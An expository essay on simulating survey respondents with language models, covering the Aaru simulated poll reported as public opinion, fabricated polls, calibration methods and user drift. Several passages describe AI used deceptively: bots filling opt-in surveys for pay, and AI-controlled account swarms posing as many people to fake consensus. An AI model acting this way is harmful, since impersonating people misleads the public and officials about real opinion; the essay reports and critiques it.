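Wang and colleagues cite the legal scholar Katrina Geddes, who warns that cheap prediction will make letting people decide for themselves seem increasingly expensive. With the perfect machine, that could happen without malice. Each time the council skips a consultation, it saves money and gets the same answer, and residents could gradually lose their say without any single decision appearing to take it away.

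### The case for simulating people anyway

Defenders of simulation can point out that pollsters already use some people's answers to represent people who never answered. If young men are 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, a pollster counts each young man's answer twice. The second count represents, in effect, a young man who didn't respond. Pollsters also use statistical models to estimate opinion in districts where they interviewed hardly anyone. A language model that fills in missing answers seems to differ from these methods only in degree.

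The comparison shows that critics can't object to every estimate of what absent people think. But the pollster estimates the missing men's views from other young men's answers to the same question, and the missing men had the chance to answer. The share of simulated answers also matters. If 80% of the answers are real and accurate, and the other 20% are simulated and wrong by ten points, the total is off by two points. If all the answers are simulated with the same error, the total is off by ten. Weighting therefore supports using a model to fill gaps in a survey, but not to replace the survey.

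A more ambitious claim is that simulation *includes people no survey reaches*. Lin lists studying inaccessible populations as one use of simulated participants, as a complement to research with people. Some of the proposals that Agnew and colleagues reviewed suggest simulating racial minorities or "vulnerable populations". The idea is appealing because groups such as homeless people and undocumented migrants are hard to survey and missing from most polls, and a policy that ignores them may hurt them badly.

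The people surveys miss are often missing from the training text too. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet, and mention cultures that pass on knowledge mainly by speech. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports that every model did far worse than human respondents when tested with personas for Bangladesh that varied by religion, gender and politics. In richer countries, too, Ratto found larger errors for people with low incomes and little education. Researchers also can't check such a simulation without reaching the people it replaces.

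Simulating a group can also hide the fact that nobody asked its real members. An official who sees "no data" beside "undocumented migrants" in a report may feel obliged to send someone to find them, but may think they have already been heard if the entry is a simulated "62% in favour". Simulation does widen inclusion when it helps researchers reach people, for instance by testing whether a questionnaire makes sense before an expensive trip to a remote region. As a replacement for asking people, it is easiest to justify when they can't be asked at all, because a historian who simulates medieval farmers may get them wrong but doesn't take away their chance to speak.

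The proposal to use models to spare people distress is the hardest for critics to dismiss. Agnew and colleagues concede that a researcher might accept all the practical faults of simulation to protect participants. Someone has to decide which messages are too violent or hateful for a website, and reading thousands of them can harm the reader. A model can do much of that work, which would spare the people it replaces a miserable job but leave some of them without the income.

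Some have proposed using simulated people to research suicide, so that nobody has to question those at risk. In Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*, Matt Hodgkinson of the Committee on Publication Ethics calls this "incredibly risky", because a false picture of suicidal people could lead to treatments that fail them. A careful interview poses limited danger to participants, and a researcher can watch for it, but a mistaken treatment could harm patients who never took part in the study.

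People may also want to speak for themselves, even about painful subjects. Wang and colleagues found less evidence that participants used chatbots to answer than an earlier study of online workers had suggested. They suspect that many wanted to answer for themselves, because the replies about being non-binary in America were full of emotional and personal stories. Agnew and colleagues suggest asking communities whether they want to give up their role in research. Some may well say yes, especially if researchers have surveyed them many times and changed nothing. A simulation that reuses their earlier answers with their agreement could then save them a lot of trouble.

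Finally, a *rough estimate may be better than no consultation*. A small town that can't afford a survey will decide on the rent cap anyway, and its councillors will rely on their own impressions and on the most vocal people at meetings. Even an imperfect simulation would be an improvement if it were more accurate than the councillors' guesses.

The available evidence suggests that models mostly return what well-read people already assume. *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?* (Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos, 2026) compared a survey of 420 Silicon Valley software workers with simulations by five models. Among the survey's surprising results, 74% of the workers felt compelled to follow instructions that conflicted with their values, and political centrists cared least about ethical problems. None of the models captured the counterintuitive findings, and they erred in similar ways, so the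 real people looked like the outliers. This is only one survey, and the researchers chose it partly because it had surprised them, which made the test harder for the models. But a council has most to gain from consulting the public when the public's view is not what it expected.

A poor town may also do better with a small phone survey, which is cheap. If it picks 100 residents at random and they all answer, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. That is wide, but Verasight's simulated answers to less familiar questions sometimes missed by more, and a council that relied on a simulation would not know the size or direction of its error. Two councillors could phone 100 people in a week. They could also write down the comments of people whose situation the question doesn't fit, such as a lodger who is neither a tenant nor an owner and was left out of the draft law.

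Miklian and colleagues recommend using simulated answers before or after fieldwork to identify the assumptions researchers bring to it. A town could do the same by having a model list likely objections to the cap, then asking residents which of them they actually have. If a council has no time to ask anyone, as in a flood, it may reasonably act on a simulation, as the surgeon acts for an unconscious patient, but it should ask people as soon as they can answer.

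## What happens when machine-made answers are taken for public opinion?

A council that consults a simulation knows that nobody was asked, but people who read the result in the news may not know this. On 19 March 2026 the American news outlet Axios published *Olivia Walton*, an interview with the founder of a maternal health centre at Heartland Forward, a think tank in Arkansas. The interview cited "findings" that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The findings came from a simulation by Aaru, a start-up in New York, and no people had answered any questions.

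### From simulation to news story

Heartland Forward disclosed the method, but not where most readers would look. *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a sheet of results, reports that 52.6% of respondents trust physicians and 52.1% trust nurses. A note at the end explains that Aaru simulates "thousands of individuals". The press release from Heartland Forward (2026) announces "a clear national mandate" and describes what Americans in every region support. It mentions "simulation-based polling" only near the end, where it still describes the method as surveying adults across the United States.

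Axios later added that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm", with an editor's note about the change. The corrected sentence still presents the output as what a majority of people trust. Twelve days after the interview, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) reported that 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue, without mentioning that the figure came from the same simulation. Reporting the number without the method was enough to make a simulated result look like public opinion, even if nobody lied.

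Some of the figures would be odd even if they were clearly labeled as simulated. According to the press release, nearly 60% of Americans report that they or someone close to them has had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. Simulated respondents have never been pregnant and have no friends or family whose experiences they could report. The figure can only be an estimate of how many real people would report such complications, yet an official might use it to plan maternity services.

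The majority trust in physicians is also uncertain, because 52.6% is only 2.6 points above half and Verasight's simulations were up to 12.8 points off on less familiar questions. Heartland Forward also reports that physicians and nurses have majority trust in every audience, including groups defined by gender. If men and women each make up half the population and both are above 50%, neither can be above 55.2% when the total is 52.6%, so they can differ by about five points at most. Men and women may really agree that closely, but flattening would produce the same pattern.

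The simulation may still have been broadly right about policy. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported that in July the same Heartland Forward project commissioned a survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which 13 of 15 policy proposals had at least 80% support. The questions were different, so the survey doesn't test Aaru's figures, but critics of the March story would be unwise to object only that the simulation was inaccurate.

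The best-known critics, Weatherby and Recht (2026), wrote in their New York Times essay *It's Called Silicon Sampling, and It's Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling* that Aaru's findings "were made up". That is too harsh a description of Aaru's method, which draws on demographic and behavioural data, but it fairly describes the sentence Axios printed, which reported an attitude that nobody had expressed. In a passage quoted in Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, they also warned that simulated polls could "influence public opinion itself".

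Key quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver as saying that if he were running a campaign, he would spend more on reaching a representative sample of voters, because his competitors wouldn't have that data. 50+1 (2026), a website that averages polls, announced that it would exclude simulated polls and any poll that mixes simulated respondents with real ones. Averaging works because pollsters make partly different mistakes. Simulations often draw on the same text and the same earlier polls, so they are likely to share errors that averaging would not remove.

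Aaru claims in a note on the results sheet that its approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to factors such as bias. Research on simulated respondents contradicts this. Fortune (2026) reports that Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh tells potential clients "Do not trust us", and that the company's simulation of New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count. Anyone can check an election prediction against the official result, but checking a simulated figure for trust in nurses requires asking people.

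Gallup, one of the oldest polling companies, is testing simulated respondents built from interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter promise that Gallup will not use them for its published population estimates or present them as human responses. Heartland Forward would have had to change the headline figure in its press release, or the verb used with it, to meet that standard.

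### What is public opinion?

Whether a simulation can count as a poll depends on what a poll is supposed to measure. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that "public opinion" refers both to the beliefs people hold and to the answers they give in imperfect surveys. According to The New York Review of Books, before George Gallup popularised polling in the 1930s, politicians judged opinion by the size and noise of crowds and by journalists' reports.

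The most common view today is that public opinion is the sum of private attitudes, with each person counted once. The political scientist Philip Converse defended this in 1987 as the meaning most people had come to accept. If he is right, an accurate simulated poll gives the correct total, and simulated polls can be faulted only for error or mislabelling.

But Converse's earlier research complicates this view. In 1964 he reported that when interviewers put the same policy questions to the same people two years apart, many changed sides as if at random. He concluded that these people had no real attitude and had answered to be obliging. Later scholars blamed vague questions for part of the instability. Whatever the cause, a pollster can discover the instability by asking real people twice. If a simulated respondent gives two different answers, the difference may come only from the temperature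 setting, which controls how random the model's output is.

In 1948 the sociologist Herbert Blumer rejected the idea that public opinion is a sum of individual opinions. He argued that it forms when groups with unequal influence argue and put pressure on officials, and that a poll of separate individuals misses this. Suppose 58% of a city mildly favours a rent cap, while members of a landlords' association fill the council chamber every week. A councillor who knows only the poll result doesn't understand the politics of rent. By Blumer's argument, a simulated poll would measure the wrong thing, just as an ordinary poll does. A more elaborate simulation could include the association, but only real landlords can attend meetings and put pressure on councillors.

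Blumer's account favours people who are already organised, and a poll can correct for that by counting the tenant who never joins anything. 50+1 cites the political scientist Sidney Verba, who valued surveys because they give everyone an equal chance to take part. A simulated poll lacks both the group pressure in Blumer's account and the individual participation that Verba valued.

In his early 1970s essay *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu attacked three assumptions behind polls: that everyone can form an opinion, that all opinions carry the same weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He argued that polls impose the questions of whoever pays for them and then hide the people who decline to answer.

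This objection is particularly damaging to simulated polls because simulated respondents almost never say "don't know". When real people say it, they warn the pollster that the question may mean little to them. In Heartland Forward's results, only 21.7% of simulated respondents were "deeply familiar" with maternal mortality, yet 75.7% supported extending a public health insurance programme for new mothers. A real survey might show the same pattern, but it would also show how many people answered "don't know".

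Ordinary polls also depend on statistical adjustment. Morris (2026) notes in *All polls are models now* that Pew weights its panel by a dozen variables. But an adjusted poll still starts with new answers. If the public lost trust in nurses last week, some respondents would say so, whereas a simulation would miss the change unless its designers had given it the news.

### How counterfeit opinion enters public life

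Reporting a simulation as a poll is often an honest mistake, but invented numbers can spread in the same way. In August 2026 an unknown firm called Median Strategies published polls of three races, then admitted it had fabricated them as a "social experiment". One gave Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass a lead of about 12 points. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that her campaign shared the poll as evidence of momentum and a newspaper covered it. The New York Times and 50+1 had left the firm's polls out of their databases because it hadn't supplied basic information, such as who ran it. But 50+1's Mary Radcliffe admitted that she might have included the polls if the firm had given plausible answers to her questions.

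A poll of real people can also contain automated answers. Someone looking for money can sign up for opt-in surveys under several accounts and have AI fill in the forms. Pew Research Center calculates that five accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, would bring in $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's own randomly selected panel can't open a second account, and they take fewer than two surveys a month for an average of $11 each, so someone cheating there would make about $22 a month.

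Pew's calculation shows a strong incentive for fraud but doesn't measure how common it is. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), Pew surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024 and asked them four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station. One in ten said they had been there, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four. But reviewers judged that AI had probably written only about 1% of the answers to an open question. Most of the bogus respondents Pew caught in 2024 may have been people clicking through as fast as possible. However, the reviewers could recognise only the obvious cases of AI writing, and models have improved greatly since then.

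These false answers affect some groups more than others. People who claimed to be under 30 or Hispanic failed the trap questions especially often, and Mercer thinks many of those claims were false. This may help explain why opt-in polls have been wrong about young adults. Screening out everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%, but keeping only people whose names matched a voter list raised it to 12%.

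Very few fake answers may be enough to change a poll's result. In several major polls before the 2024 election, a few dozen would have reversed the predicted winner, according to Digital Watch's *Poll manipulation by AI threatens democratic accuracy, according to a new study*, which describes research at Dartmouth College. For example, if 490 of 1,000 respondents support one candidate and 480 support the other, adding eleven fake answers for the second candidate reverses the lead. However, a one-point lead in a poll of that size is well within sampling error, so reversing it would change the headline much more than what a careful reader should conclude.

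The last route creates the appearance of a crowd without using a poll. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes sets of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a common aim in different voices and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Such accounts could make a minority view look like a consensus across groups that usually disagree. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes these systems from networks of fake personas that people still direct. It concludes that the components exist, but that nobody has shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use.

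Simpler ways of faking public opinion are already in use. Before the British elections of May 2026, people on Facebook shared a video of street interviews in which almost every voter backed Reform UK. Full Fact found that AI had generated all of the interviews. Fake support can also reach officials directly. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the US communications regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. That campaign didn't need language models, but they could have made each comment different.

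An agency can limit the damage by treating comments as a source of reasons, since a good argument about internet rules is worth reading whoever or whatever wrote it, but the number of comments loses its value. Some machine-written comments are genuine, and Schroeder and colleagues accept that tools used openly, without impersonation, could help people who lack time or don't write the language well to take part. If officials begin to dismiss anything that sounds like a chatbot, they will ignore these people along with the fakes.

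### Which effects have researchers measured?

Counterfeit opinion can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a resident thinks it equally likely that 60% or 40% of her city supports a rent cap. She then sees five posts about it, all in favour. If five residents chosen at random wrote them, the odds in favour of the higher figure are

(0.6 / 0.4)⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1

so she should be about 88% sure that most of the city supports the cap. If one random resident wrote all five, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If a campaign wrote them and would have done so whatever the city thought, she has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. The harm comes from the false impression that the voices are independent.

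People tend to follow a false signal of popularity, at least in small things. In 2013, Lev Muchnik and colleagues reported an experiment in which they gave randomly chosen comments on a news website a single fake upvote. Those comments finished with ratings about 25% higher on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect because other users corrected it. The experiment is solid evidence about ratings, but approving of a comment is easier than changing one's mind about rent.

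Evidence from real influence campaigns is less alarming. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content. AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run operations, as Schroeder and colleagues argue, but cheaper posts don't guarantee a wider audience. Velez and colleagues' stealth chatbot also had little effect, partly because few people encountered its argument. The claim that swarms will shift public opinion is a conjecture, and Schroeder and colleagues present it as conditional.

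Within fifteen minutes of the fake Los Angeles poll in August 2026, the price of a bet on Bass on the prediction market Kalshi rose from about 63 cents to 65, as Peoples and colleagues report. Little money had been changing hands, so a few bettors could have caused the rise. The fake Wisconsin poll that month caused no visible price movement. It put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in the Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). One result can't show whether the poll encouraged Hong's supporters, made them complacent or did nothing.

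Politicians respond to information about public opinion. Bailey (2024) thinks polls "surely influenced" Kamala Harris's support for fracking, which is plausible but unmeasured. An experiment published in 2011 provides better evidence. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Nobody has run the experiment with simulated figures, but legislators who trusted them would presumably respond in the same way. Their votes could then move closer to their districts' wishes if the figures were accurate, or further away if they were wrong.

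Published simulations may also affect *later models*. A story that attributes 88% to "Americans" looks the same to a web crawler collecting training text whether or not anyone asked them. 50+1 warns of a feedback loop if simulations then draw on polls that already include simulated data. A simple calculation shows when this would become serious. Suppose each new simulation adds an error of b points in the same direction and also inherits a share s of the previous simulation's error. Over many rounds the total approaches

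b / (1 − s)

With b = 2, the error grows from 2 points to 4 if s = 0.5, and to 20 if s = 0.9. New surveys of real people keep s low, so the danger would be greatest on obscure questions, where the only published figure may come from a simulation.

No one has measured s for simulated polls, and this loop remains a conjecture. There is more evidence for its first part, in which people publish text so that models will absorb it. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people read, apparently so that web crawlers will collect them.

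### Simulated focus groups in campaigns

Campaigns have more reason to use simulations privately than to publish them. Semafor reported that one Californian campaign was already relying mainly on Aaru for its polling in 2024. According to Key, The Spectator reported that Morgan McSweeney, then the British prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters.

Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose rules for when a party may replace a focus group, a guided discussion among perhaps six to ten voters, with a simulated one. The rules depend mainly on what the party wants to know. To learn how voters make sense of an issue, it has to watch real people interrupt, hesitate and persuade each other. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift from their assigned views towards the model's usual ones, and leave out minority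 opinions. To compare a few slogans, a party may begin with a simulation, but it needs better evidence as the stakes rise:

| What the party wants to do | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand how voters think, at any level of risk | A discussion among real people, with AI only assisting |
| Compare messages for internal learning | Simulated voters, even ones invented from a prompt |
| Compare messages to guide decisions it can reverse | Simulated voters built from real data, preferably corrected by real people |
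| Choose paid advertisements or target voters | Simulations corrected by real people, then live groups or experiments before release |

Novelli and colleagues imagine a party testing three messages. Message A does best in the simulation, but real swing voters in live groups respond more strongly to B, and their doubts about A differ from those the simulation predicted. The party chooses B. The example shows how live groups can correct a simulation, though it is not evidence that simulations go wrong in this way.

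Even with these rules, the low cost of simulations makes it tempting to repeat them until one gives the desired result. A party leader who dislikes a result can order another run with slightly different personas. If each run has a one in five chance of favouring the leader's preferred slogan, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Novelli and colleagues call this "results shopping" and recommend that one team commission a simulation and another interpret it, which would help only if the second team saw every run.

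They also want to ban some uses: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, working out how to discourage targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation. The last two are wrong however a campaign does them. The first ban is harder to defend, because parties have long studied their opponents' supporters with real focus groups, and an attack may be true and relevant criticism. A ban would have to be justified by simulation making dishonest attacks much easier, which is an argument against dishonesty more than against the research.

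Even harmless uses of simulation might gradually make parties worse at listening. Novelli and colleagues fear that if strategists always choose simulations that take hours over focus groups that take weeks, they will lose the skill of telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm. They argue that this would be worse than losing mental arithmetic to calculators, because the skill depends on constant practice and a party can't rebuild it in the middle of an electoral crisis. They accept that a party too poor to run focus groups might gain from simulation. Their prediction that strategists will lose the skill is reasonable, but it rests on research into automation in other kinds of work, not on any study of parties.

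Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who has studied campaign technology since 1996, is more worried about what leaders would do with the results. Interviewed for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), she describes leaders who ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public, which gets its idea of what matters partly from its leaders. If a simulation wrongly shows that nobody cares about rents, for example, candidates may stop mentioning rents, and voters may hear less about them and care less. The false result would then have helped to cause the indifference it described. This is a conjecture too, though each step is familiar from ordinary politics.

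Some people who sell the technology share the concern. James He, whose company Artificial Societies simulates audiences for businesses, told Key that politicians need to "feel the pain and the joy" of the people they represent. He would like policymakers to consult simulations and also talk to those affected. Campaigns can use AI for those conversations too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some now send AI-written text messages to hear from more voters than before.

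Asking a simulation instead of the public is attractive partly because it can be done in secret. Key observes that British governments often seem to leak budget plans to see how people react, and then appear to retreat from policies they never announced. A minister who tested a tax rise on simulated voters would avoid that embarrassment. But the people who would pay the tax would lose the chance a leak gives them to organise and object, and the minister could prepare answers to their objections before they knew about the plan.

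## What must researchers show before simulated answers count as evidence?

Hullman and colleagues describe three ways researchers use simulated answers. Some check a simulation against existing human answers, then trust it on questions nobody has asked people. Others use simulations only to decide what to test on people. The rest interview a smaller number of people and use their answers to correct the simulated ones, a method called *statistical calibration*.

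Hullman and colleagues see a place for all three in exploratory work, but they argue that only calibration offers the kind of guarantee scientists expect from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance.

### When can simulated answers replace human ones?

Models can reproduce how people play trust games, in which one player decides how much money to risk on another. Some researchers have concluded that scientists can use models to study human trust more broadly. This assumes that a simulation that works in one setting will work in a related one. Hullman and colleagues draw on an econometric analysis by Ludwig and colleagues to give two conditions that would make the assumption safe.

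One condition is *no training leakage*. If the model's training text included the trust games but not the new situations, its score on the games is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere. The researcher therefore needs either a model with published training data or questions written after training ended. Developers of the large commercial models that imitate people best usually publish a cut-off date but no list of the training data. A researcher can avoid the problem by listing every situation of interest, such as all versions of a bargaining game with two to ten players, and checking the model against people on a random selection. The error on the selection is then a fair estimate of the error on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of it.

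The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Take the town where 60% of tenants and 40% of homeowners support a rent cap, and two simulations that each get 90% of residents right:

| | Tenants | Homeowners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Errors follow the stereotype | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
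| Errors fall at random | 58% | 42% | 16 points |

In the second row, the model turns some opposed tenants into supporters and some homeowners who support the cap into opponents, which doubles the gap. In the last row, it flips one answer in ten regardless of who gave it. Even that shrinks the gap, because tenants have more supporters to lose and homeowners have more opponents. The error in the gap is always

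average error among tenants − average error among homeowners

and the overall accuracy rate says nothing about this difference.

Hullman and colleagues cite a computer experiment by Egami and colleagues in which 90% of a model's labels were correct. A regression that treated the labels as human data gave an estimate that was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, rather than 95%. The intervals allow for sampling error but not for labeling errors that depend on the variable under study.

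Researchers could check this condition by comparing the simulated answers with human answers to the same questions. But if they already have enough human answers to be sure the condition holds, they hardly need the simulation.

### Choosing what to test on people

Using a simulation only to decide what to ask is safer, because people still supply the evidence. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* with the Baltimore Area Survey, a yearly survey of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. They used GPT-4.1 to simulate each of the 1,271 people who had answered in 2025, based on the person's traits and answers to 258 questions. The simulated residents then answered 22 questions that were new for 2026. The researchers registered these answers as predictions on 8 July, before the new survey began, so the model can't have memorised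 the results.

After 1,161 residents had answered, the researchers compared the predicted order of the questions with the real one. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.71 for the average answer, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical predictions from the 2025 data. The simulation was also good at predicting which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88) and Black from White residents (0.68).

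It was poor at predicting which questions would get the most varied answers (0.31) or divide conservatives from liberals (0.08). The second failure is partly excusable because conservatives and liberals differed little on these questions, many of which were about things like local shops and open windows. Even two random halves of the human sample agreed only at 0.35 on how the questions ranked by that difference.

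A survey designer with room for ten of these questions could have used the ranking, but not the percentages. For example, the simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5% had. The 0.71 also comes from only 22 questions in one metropolitan area, so it has a wide margin of error (0.34 to 0.90).

Screening for messages that change minds is harder, because most candidates don't work. Cui, Li and Zhou found hit and false-positive rates of about three-quarters each. Suppose 10 of 100 messages work. At those rates, screening by simulation would select about 8 of the 10 that work and 68 of the 90 that don't. About one in ten of the selected messages would work, which is no better than picking at random.

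Picking the messages with the largest predicted effects should do better, since models are fairly good at ranking effects. But Hullman and colleagues point out that many effects in social science are small, and a slight bias matters most when effects are small. In one set of simulated experiments they describe, the model got the direction of 10 of 12 effects right, and both failures were among the smaller effects.

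### Correcting a simulation with real answers

In statistical calibration, researchers interview some people and also simulate those same people. The average difference shows how far off the simulation is, and they add it to the simulated result:

estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) for the people interviewed

Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, a presentation for the US National Academies, sums this up as "synthetic mean + bias correction".

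Suppose a pollster simulates 10,000 residents of a city, and 62% of them support a rent cap. The pollster also interviews 500 real residents. Of these, 54% support the cap, compared with 60% of their simulated counterparts. The simulation therefore overstates support among these 500 people by six points, and subtracting that error from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 56% for the city.

The standard error of the estimate depends on how much the difference between human and simulated answers varies from person to person. If its variance is 0.16, the standard error is

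√(0.16 / 500 + 0.24 / 10,000) ≈ 0.019

where 0.24 is the variance of the simulated answers. The 500 interviews alone would give √(0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.022. To get from 0.022 to 0.019 without a simulation, the pollster would need about 720 interviews, so the simulation has saved about 220.

That is a good result, but it takes a good model. With yes-or-no answers, a variance of 0.16 means that the model gave the right answer for about 84% of the people interviewed. With a worse model, adding the full correction can make the estimate less precise than the interviews alone. Newer versions of the method therefore include a factor, λ, that controls how much the simulation counts:

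estimate = human average + λ × (average of all simulated answers − average of simulated answers for the people interviewed)

With λ = 1, this is the same estimate as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. The researcher picks the λ that gives the smallest standard error. In the example, that is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 55.3%. The table shows how many ordinary interviews the 500 would be worth if the averages stayed the same but the model were better or worse at predicting individuals:

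| People the model gets right | Full correction (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 720 | 880 |
| 76% | 500 | 670 |
| 70% | 400 | 590 |
| 60% | 300 | 520 |
| 51% (chance) | 250 | 500 |

The gain vanishes when the model's answers are unrelated to the answers of the people it simulates. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the share of interviews a researcher can save is about R², the share of the variation in human answers that the model's predictions explain. A model that explains half the variation would cut the number of interviews needed by about half. The digital twins whose answers correlated at about 0.2 with those of the real people explained about 4% of the variation, so they would save about 20 interviews out of 500.

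Adding simulated answers to human ones has so far produced modest gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Gligorić reports a gain of about 15% from adding 10,000 simulated answers to those of 100 people in a study of what Americans eat. If a four-week survey costs $20,000, as Gligorić estimates, and the full cost is proportional to the number of interviews, a 15% gain would save about $2,600 before subtracting the cost of the simulation.

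Better models should increase these gains, but only up to a point, because people's own answers are inconsistent.

Calibration also depends on who the 500 people are. They and the 10,000 simulated residents must come from the same population, or the pollster must be able to weight them to match. If the 500 joined an opt-in panel, the correction removes the model's error for people who join such panels, which may differ from its error for the whole city. The pollster also must not train the model on the 500 people's answers, because it would then look more accurate for them than it is for everyone else. The formulas also require reasonably large samples. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* found noticeable departures from the formulas with fewer than 20 human answers.

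Correcting the city's average doesn't correct the figures for groups within it. In the town where the simulation was 15 points too high for tenants and 15 too low for homeowners, the average correction is zero, and the estimates for both groups stay as wrong as before. To report on tenants, the pollster has to interview enough tenants. Hullman and colleagues suggest that a researcher who has enough human answers for a reliable correction may find that those answers alone settle the question.

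### One question, many possible simulations

The pollster in the example with 10,000 residents could run many different simulations, depending on the model, the prompt, the settings and how much the model is told about each person. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows how much these choices can change the results. Cummins took 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. The correlation between their two scores was 0.26. When Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

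The closest simulation used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. At a temperature of 1.5 the result was −0.18, and at 0.5 it was zero. A researcher who tried only one of these settings would have had no reason to suspect that the others gave different results.

Part of this disagreement comes from the small sample of 85 people. When Cummins split the real participants into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as a simulation's correlation typically differed from that of one half. But chance differences in who was sampled can't explain why simulations of the same 85 people disagreed so widely with each other.

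Cummins also reran the third study by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 had reproduced the pattern of associations between survey answers, with a correlation of 0.72 between its pattern and the human one. The rerun used 500 of the respondents and 66 combinations of newer models, prompts and settings. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, except in 13 combinations that didn't produce enough usable answers to calculate it. The original finding therefore held for some simulations and not for others.

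Researchers can't count on finding the best settings once and reusing them. GPT-3.5 with full information at a temperature of 1.5 did best in this second study, but it had been among the worse combinations at recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones either.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports the same problem in a test of anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 versions of the test, models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Vaccaro warns that a researcher could pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present their agreement as proof that the finding is robust.

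### Does a simulated experiment work like a real one?

In a real experiment, researchers randomly assign the message each person reads. The groups are therefore alike on average, and any later difference between them comes from the message or from luck. A simulated experiment seems even better controlled, because the researcher can show both messages to the same persona.

A persona prompt leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from everything in the prompt, including the message being tested. In the training text, people who read landlords' leaflets differ in politics and wealth from people who read tenants' leaflets, so changing the leaflet can also change the kind of person the model simulates. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this *user drift*. They argue that a simulated experiment is more like an observational study,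 in which researchers compare people who chose different leaflets for themselves.

Suppose neither leaflet has any effect on anyone. Democrats support the cap at a rate of 80% and Republicans at 30%, and the prompt doesn't mention party. If the tenants' leaflet makes 60% of the simulated readers Democrats and the landlords' leaflet makes 40% of them Democrats, support will be

- tenants' leaflet: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60%
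- landlords' leaflet: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50%

The simulation shows a ten-point effect that doesn't exist. Drift can also hide a real effect.

Researchers can detect drift by asking simulated people about something the message can't change, such as their race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call this a *negative control outcome*. Lin and colleagues gave six models personas with only an age and a sex. Some answered political survey questions after a leading statement, and others discussed a book or film with a chatbot told to praise or criticise it. In most tests, the simulated people's fixed traits differed substantially between the two conditions. Two small, older models, which the researchers had expected to be the worst at working out unstated context, showed little drift in the film test. More capable models may therefore be more prone to drift.

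Adding the right details to the persona often reduced drift. For several models, specifying region, income, education and marital status at first increased it, while including answers to questions closely related to the experiment reduced it. The estimated effects changed as the researchers added details and then levelled off, which suggests that drift had distorted the first estimates. A stable estimate can still be wrong about real people, because the adjustment only makes the simulated groups more alike.

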